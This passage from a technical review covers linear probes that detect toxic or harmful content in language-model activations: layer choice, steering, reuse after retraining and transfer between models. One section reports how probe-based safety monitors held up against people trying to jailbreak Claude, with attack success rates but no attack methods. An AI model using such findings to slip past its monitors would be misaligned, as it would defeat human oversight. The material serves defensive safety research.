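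*Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar et al., 2025) found that toxicity detection in models that generate text was best 60% to 80% of the way through the layers. But its layer classifiers had an AUROC of only about 0.63 on English comments in Llama-3.1 and a Mistral model, so the position of the peak is less reliable evidence of where toxicity is easiest to detect.

### Recognising toxic text and producing it

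Lee and colleagues located toxicity in GPT-2's middle and late MLP blocks partly because they looked for vectors that push the output towards toxic words. Waldis and colleagues measured how well a model's activations reflect the toxicity of text it has processed. They suggest that lower layers build up this information and upper layers turn it into words. Both results can be right if models recognise toxic text mostly in early layers and produce it mostly in late ones.

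Of the four scenarios, only Backward predicts toxicity before the model has written anything. Even in that scenario, a probe can do fairly well by detecting toxicity in the prompt, since more toxic prompts tend to get more toxic continuations. In the Output scenario, the model has already processed the words it wrote, so the probe may just be detecting toxicity in them.

The probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* use activations averaged over up to 64 tokens that the model generated, excluding the prompt, with labels from a toxicity classifier. This makes them more relevant to the model's own output than probes trained on other people's comments, but the activations still come from words that the model has already chosen.

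Information about the prompt does reach the continuation. In the Forward scenario, the correlation took six layers to exceed 0.60, which fits with attention gradually copying information from the prompt's tokens. Models may use this information to avoid toxic replies. Across the models that Waldis and colleagues compared, those with stronger Forward correlations wrote less toxic continuations of toxic prompts (correlation −0.89). But this comparison includes instruction-tuned models, which were both less toxic and better at encoding the prompt's toxicity. Instruction tuning could have caused both differences.

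They tested for a causal link by skipping one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10 of an untuned OLMo model. Toxicity rose by an average of 2.0 points, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. They conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity helps the model write less toxic text. But skipping a layer removes everything it does, so the model may have become more toxic for other reasons. A more specific test would be to delete only the toxicity direction and compare the effect with that of deleting random directions.

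Shaik and colleagues argue that earlier methods damage the model because they suppress neurons that detect toxicity along with those that generate it. When they zeroed the neurons that an earlier method selected in Llama-2-7B, the model's toxicity rate fell from 11.1% to zero, but its perplexity rose from 6 to more than 43,000. Their own method, EigenShift, leaves the layers unchanged and edits only the output embedding matrix. It decomposes the matrix into perpendicular directions and finds the directions along which activations just before toxic tokens score highest relative to activations just before harmless tokens. It then weakens the effect of those directions on the token scores.

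EigenShift lowered Llama-2-7B's toxicity rate to 4.7% and raised its perplexity to 9.8. In GPT-2 XL, it reduced the toxicity rate only from 8.8% to 8.0%. Because the edit comes after the last layer, it leaves the activations for any given text unchanged. A probe would therefore detect toxicity exactly as well as before, even though the model produces less of it. Changing the final token scores also reveals little about which layers made the model's reply hostile.

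### How a last-layer probe favours late layers

Part of the evidence that GPT-2 produces toxicity in late layers comes from Lee and colleagues' ranking of value vectors, which compares each vector v with a last-layer probe direction w, as if v reached the last layer unchanged. For a small change made after a given layer, let J be the matrix that converts it into the resulting change at the last layer. The full effect of v on the probe's score is then proportional to

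w · (Jv) = (Jᵀw) · v

The best direction for ranking value vectors at that layer is therefore Jᵀw. Using w itself treats J as the identity matrix, which is correct only at the last layer and usually less accurate at earlier layers.

Oskin measured an average turn of 29 degrees per layer in small models. If each layer turned every vector by that much in the same plane, a value vector written three layers before the end would turn by 87 degrees. If it ended up exactly along w, its cosine with w must have been only 0.05 when it was written. It would rank below many unrelated vectors, since the highest cosine among 98,304 random vectors would be about 0.14. A later vector that pointed only roughly along w would rank far higher, even if it had less effect on the score.

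This bias doesn't invalidate the late contributions, and one of the top-ranked toxic vectors came from layer 12 of 24. But early neurons that affect toxicity mainly through later layers will be missing from the ranking, and we can't tell from the ranking how many there are.

Steering experiments can have this problem too. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) subtracted last-layer probe directions at four depths of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large.

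| Layer | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.356 |
| 12 | 0.309 |
| 24 | 0.164 |
| 36 | 0.089 |

The direct effect of steering on token scores is greatest at the last layer, because no later layer can undo or dilute the change. The direction may also be wrong for layer 1. Testing whether early layers matter less would have required directions fitted at each layer. The figures also need checking, because the paper reports the same text diversity, to four decimal places, for steering at layers 1, 12 and 24, even though toxicity differed greatly.

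### Directions for different kinds of toxicity

Even at one layer, a single direction may not cover all kinds of toxicity. Cho and colleagues trained separate last-layer probes for insults, obscenity, threats, identity hate and other toxic comments. Before any adjustment, the probes for insults and obscenity had a cosine similarity of 0.76, while those for obscenity and threats had a cosine similarity of 0.18. The average over all pairs was 0.36, well above the 0.03 expected by chance in 1,280 dimensions.

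These cosines depend partly on the labels. About 9,600 of the toxic comments carry roughly 18,200 category labels between them, so many insults also count as obscene and their probes are bound to be similar. Only 478 comments are threats, which makes that direction noisier and lowers its cosines. The researchers also trained probes with a penalty on the cosines, which reduced their average to 0.25 and the one between obscenity and threats to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Since such different directions classify almost equally well, we can't infer from either set of cosines how separately the model represents these categories.

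Using a separate direction for each toxicity category did help with steering. At each step, the method picks the category probe closest to the average activation and subtracts it from the last token's activation at the last layer. The table compares this with subtracting one general toxicity direction.

| Main type of toxicity in the prompt | No steering | One direction | Category directions |
|---|---|---|---|
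| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the general probe's weaker results on threats and identity hate to the scarcity of such comments in its training data. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because category directions also nearly halved toxicity for insults, which were common.

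Subtracting the identity-hate direction may lower the Perspective score only because the model stops discussing certain groups. The direction's top tokens include "gays", "homosexuals" and "Jews", so subtracting it makes the model less likely to mention these groups at all, and Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of such mentions.

Results from ProFS also suggest that toxicity has several directions. At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first axis promotes strong swearwords and the second promotes milder terms such as "damn" and "stupid". The third and fourth promote words about disclaimers and about nations and globalisation, so not every axis that distinguishes the paired texts concerns toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of axes that worked best for editing, which was two per layer for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models, and some of those ten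 may represent topics.

Swapping the toxic and harmless labels in half of the text pairs barely affected ProFS. A swap reverses the sign of a pair's difference, and singular value decomposition finds the same axes whatever the signs. ProFS therefore finds the axes along which the paired texts differ most, and these represent toxicity only to the extent that the pairs are well matched in everything else.

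## Choosing layers and reusing a probe after retraining

Anyone who builds a toxicity probe has to choose which layer it reads and, after the model is retrained, whether to keep the old probe or fit a new one. Angles between directions are a poor guide to either decision, so researchers have to measure the probe's performance on texts they didn't use to make the choice.

### Four ways to choose a layer

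Some researchers use the last layer, as Lee and colleagues did to find toxic weights in GPT-2. Its activations feed straight into the token scores, so a direction there is easy to relate to the output, but other layers may detect toxicity better. An apparent change at the last layer may also come from normalisation. Tsatsos checked the code of a widely used library and found that, for Llama and Qwen models, it returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation and every other layer's activations before any normalisation.

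Other researchers fix the depth in advance. Kramár and colleagues read Gemini's activations halfway through the model, and Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, read six models' activations about 60% of the way through. Choosing a layer this way requires no labelled texts and avoids selecting one that scores well by chance, but it may miss the best layer.

A third approach is to choose the layer with the best validation score. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Fisher discriminant at every layer of eight small models, using 500 texts, and kept the layer with the highest AUROC on another 100. In every comparison, the chosen layer's AUROC was within 0.015 of the best layer's. With only 100 validation texts, the method is unlikely to have found the exact best layer every time, so it probably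 worked because many layers were almost equally good.

Toxicity was hard to detect regardless of the layer chosen. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written examples of subtle hate speech, the probes had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.75. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the probe flags. If half of the texts are toxic, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67.

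The fourth approach is to change the activations at several layers, one at a time, and keep the layer where the change has the best effect on the output. This measures the effect that matters for steering or removing a concept, but it takes much more computation because the model has to generate or score text for every layer tested.

### How picking the best layer inflates the result

Suppose that probes at 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and that a test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.86. In practice, the errors are usually correlated because the layers are tested on the same texts and have similar activations. With a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of layers, the highest score would average about 0.83. A researcher who reported that score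 would overstate the probe's AUROC by about 0.03, since the same probe would average 0.80 on new texts.

Ermellino and colleagues note that earlier studies of single layers typically searched all layers and kept the one that did best on the whole test set. Kramár and colleagues' results show how much such a choice can matter, although they chose among random starting points for training instead of layers. They trained each type of probe from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The table compares the selected probe's test error with the test error from the median starting point and the lowest of all 100. Errors are weighted so that false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

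| Probe | Median starting point | Chosen on validation data | Chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Selected probe | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Choosing starting points using the test data would have nearly halved the reported error of two of these probes. Some of that reduction may be real, because the test data included long prompts and jailbreaks that the validation data lacked, and validation may have missed starting points that handle them well. But nobody could have identified those starting points without the test results.

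Nested validation keeps the choice of layer separate from the test. Tsatsos divided the XSTest prompts into eight groups, each with its own kind of alarming wording, and held out one group at a time. Tsatsos fitted mean differences on six of the other seven groups, scored every layer on the remaining one, and repeated this until each of the seven had been used for validation. Tsatsos then trained a probe on all seven groups, using activations from the layer with the best average score, and scored only that probe on the held-out group.

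The chosen layer varied between rounds from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. When Tsatsos fixed one layer per model, at the median of the chosen layers, the probes' AUROC on the four base models was 0.889 to 0.934, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 under nested selection. The exact layer therefore mattered little for detection here, and a paper that locates a concept at a single layer may have picked that layer because of chance variation in its data.

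### Detection and intervention favour different layers

A detector can use anything the model has computed by a given layer, but an intervention also needs later layers to respond to the change. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-3-27B, probes predicted preferences best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23. Removing a concept too early can fail because later layers can restore it. In Henry's depth-matched comparison, depth explained almost all of the apparent advantage of waiting to remove a direction until it had stopped changing between layers.

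Detection scores cannot settle the matter, even when researchers add a step that looks like an intervention. Ermellino and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe direction from unsafe prompts' activations and gave the result back to the same probe. Nearly all the labels changed to "safe", while subtracting random directions changed very few. They interpret this as evidence that the direction causes the model's behaviour. But with u = w/|w|, the new score is

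w · (h − αu) + b = (w · h + b) − α|w|

so a large enough α changes every label, whatever the model does with the direction. No later layer processes the altered activation, and the model writes nothing.

Alpman and Altun found that probes could work as detectors on a model they weren't trained on, but their preliminary attempts to write the transferred states or weights back into the model did not meet the criteria they had set in advance.

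To choose a layer for steering, researchers need to steer at each candidate layer on validation prompts, compare the layers at strengths that cause equal side effects, and then test the best layer on new prompts. Trying six strengths at each of ten layers gives 60 combinations, so the risk of picking one that did well by chance is greater than for a detector with one setting per layer.

### Combining several layers

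Instead of choosing one layer, researchers can fit a probe at each layer and average the scores, or join the activations from all L layers into one long vector and fit a single probe:

z = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w_L · h_L + b

An average of separate linear probes has the same form, but each probe's weights were fitted independently. Fitting them together allows one layer to cancel noise in another. For example, if w₂ = w and w₁ = −w, the first two terms reduce to w · (h₂ − h₁), which scores only what the second layer added to the stream. However, a joined probe has many more weights to estimate (131,072 instead of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B), so it can overfit more easily when labelled texts are scarce.

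The best evidence for joining layers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained a linear probe on the joined activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to get past the defences. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes trained on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

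Probing every layer adds little computation. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic's production system uses a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to screen every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The table compares this system with those Cunningham and colleagues tested earlier. A serious weakness here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

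| System | Computation, previous generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving comes from using a probe instead of a classifier as the first stage. The table can't show how much reading all the layers contributed to security, because the second classifier also contributed and one weakness is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

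Google DeepMind's probes get good results from one layer. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Kramár and colleagues improved their probes mainly by changing how they pooled tokens. The median error across starting points fell from 6.4% with the mean-pooled linear probe to 2.7% with the selected probe, while choosing a starting point on validation data typically lowered a probe's error by only about 0.3 percentage points. They did not test all-layer probes. The two companies studied different models and attacks, so their results don't show how much Gemini's probes would gain from more layers.

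Another option is to retrain part of the model as a detector. In research from 2025, Anthropic retrained only the final layers for safety classification, so the detector and the original model shared the earlier layers. The best method added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%.

### Reading attention and MLP outputs

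Probes can also read a block's output before it is added to the residual stream. In a forum post that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written work, Cappelli claims that MLP outputs separate harmful from harmless prompts two to six times better than the residual stream does. The largest difference was in Phi-3 Mini, with a separation of 0.39 for the MLP output and 0.06 for the stream.

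This is very weak evidence. The published script compares only eight prompts of each kind by default, and it cannot reproduce the main result because it reads the residual stream but not MLP outputs. Its measure of separation, one minus the cosine between the two class averages, is also misleading. For example, averages of (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a separation of only 0.02 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting that shared part raises the separation to 2, the maximum, but doesn't change a linear probe's AUROC, because the probe's constant b offsets the shift.

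Results from trained probes partly support the claim. He et al. compared joined probes on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of three models, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates.

| Requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Attention, +1.5 | MLP, +3.6 | Attention, +2.4 |
| Chemical | MLP, +12.0 | MLP, +6.6 | MLP, +10.9 |

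Each cell gives the best component and its lead over the residual stream in percentage points. MLP outputs were clearly best for chemical weapons, but for biological weapons in Llama they did about two points worse than the stream. Shah and colleagues' probes for categories of harm also did slightly better on attention outputs. A block's output leaves out much of the unrelated material that has built up in the stream, along with whatever earlier layers added about the concept. Whether this helps a probe seems to depend on the model and the concept, and neither team tested toxic comments. Researchers who try several components should therefore choose among them on validation data, as they would a layer.

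### Reusing a probe after distillation or instruction tuning

Tsatsos tested whether a harmful-request probe still works after training changes the model's weights. Each of the four base models had an instruction-tuned successor from its developer and a distilled successor that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos applied the base model's probe to both successors at the same layer, keeping the original scaling of each coordinate, and also fitted new probes for comparison. The angle is between the mean differences before and after training.

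| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: old / new probe | Instruction-tuned: angle | Instruction-tuned: old / new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 / 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 / 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 / 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 / 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 / 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 / 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 / 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 / 0.948 |

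The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models. On OR-Bench prompts, which weren't in any probe's training data, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. New probes still did better on XSTest in all eight cases, by up to 0.033.

A turn of 35 degrees lowers the old probe's AUROC only slightly. If the old probe pointed along the old mean difference and the noise were equal in every direction, a turn of θ would multiply the separation between the classes along the probe by cos θ. For the distilled Llama, the new probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to class averages 2.09 standard deviations apart. Multiplying by cos 35.1°, or 0.82, gives 1.71, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.886. The predicted loss in AUROC from using the old probe instead of the new one is 0.044, and the measured loss was 0.033.

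Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of each turn was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so did not affect its score. This explanation is tentative because the estimates for individual models have margins of 11 to 19 percentage points. The successors' classes were also slightly easier to separate, which helped offset the turn.

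Tsatsos found that distillation turned 38 control directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. These were computed from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Other kinds of training may have very different effects. In a preliminary test, the safety directions of models trained only by reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 to the originals, whereas Nabi found an average of 0.453 for a different concept in a different model trained by reinforcement learning. Reusing a probe can also fail. Instruction tuning turned Gemma-3's direction by 73 degrees, which caused an old probe to miss most harmful prompts.

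A probe's threshold may stop working after retraining even if the probe still ranks prompts correctly. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% in the base models.

### Moving a probe to a different model

Two models trained separately have no shared coordinates, and their vectors may have different lengths, so a probe's weights mean nothing in the other model without a map between them. Alpman and Altun fitted such a map using 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With aᵢ and bᵢ as the two models' activations on sentence i, after subtracting each model's average, they chose R to minimise

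the sum over sentences of |Raᵢ − bᵢ|²

while allowing R only to rotate or reflect the space, or drop dimensions when the sizes differ. The old direction w then becomes Rw in the new model. They tested this on 30 ordered pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. The table gives the AUROC for the first 12 pairs.

| Test data | Mean difference, fitted on new model | Mean difference, moved | Logistic regression, moved |
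|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (assistant conversations) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| XSTest (unsafe questions) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA (true answers) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

The mean-difference probe transferred best between models because it does not correct for noise. That correction gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little, and those directions matched poorly between models. On TruthfulQA, a probe with almost the full correction scored 0.853 on its original model but only 0.602 on the new one. Tuning a probe's regularisation on its original model can therefore make the probe worse on the next.

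The moved direction did not need to closely match one fitted to the new model. On MATH-500, the cosine between the two was only 0.13, yet the moved direction kept about 95% of the AUROC above chance. Maps that fitted the 600 sentences more closely gave worse probes, because they reduced their error on ordinary prose by shrinking directions that vary little in such text, including some that the probes needed.

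Transfer was worse when the label described the model's behaviour. For a probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user, the mean difference's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so a correct label for one was often wrong for another. The same distinction should matter for toxicity. Labels for whether a comment is abusive can be reused because they don't depend on the model reading it, but a probe that predicts whether a model will answer with abuse needs labels from the new model.

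A method that uses every layer did worse than a moved logistic probe that uses one. It describes the activations at each layer by their similarity to a shared set of sentences, and its median AUROC across the four tasks was 0.712, which is 0.108 below the probe's. Differences in vector length between layers and models seem to explain some of the gap. Combining four layers did help against attackers who had 20 attempts to disguise each prompt, raising detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 50% to 64%, though a probe trained on the new model reached 83%.

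Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe whenever the original texts are available. A moved probe did no better than one trained on about four labelled examples from the new model on XSTest, or 57 on MATH-500. Moving a probe is mainly useful when the labelled texts have been deleted or privacy rules prevent their use.

### Checks for a new layer or checkpoint

For a toxicity probe, these results suggest the following sequence.

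1. Decide whether the probe will detect toxic text, predict toxic replies or guide an intervention, and set aside final test texts from sources not used for fitting.
2. Choose the layer, component and regularisation on validation texts only. If several layers score about the same, treat them as tied.
3. Run the old probe unchanged and fit a new one to the same texts. If only the old probe does badly, the model still encodes the information but the old direction no longer reads it well. If both do badly, try another layer or pooling method.
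4. Compare both probes with a word-count classifier, and include friendly swearing and abuse without swearwords in the test.
5. Reset the threshold on harmless texts like those the probe will meet in use, then measure how much toxicity it catches. Alpman and Altun aimed for 5% false alarms on XSTest but got 31% when they set the threshold on harmless prompts from another dataset.
6. Before using the direction to change the model, test the intervention itself at that layer against random directions and a direction for swearing, with equal side effects.
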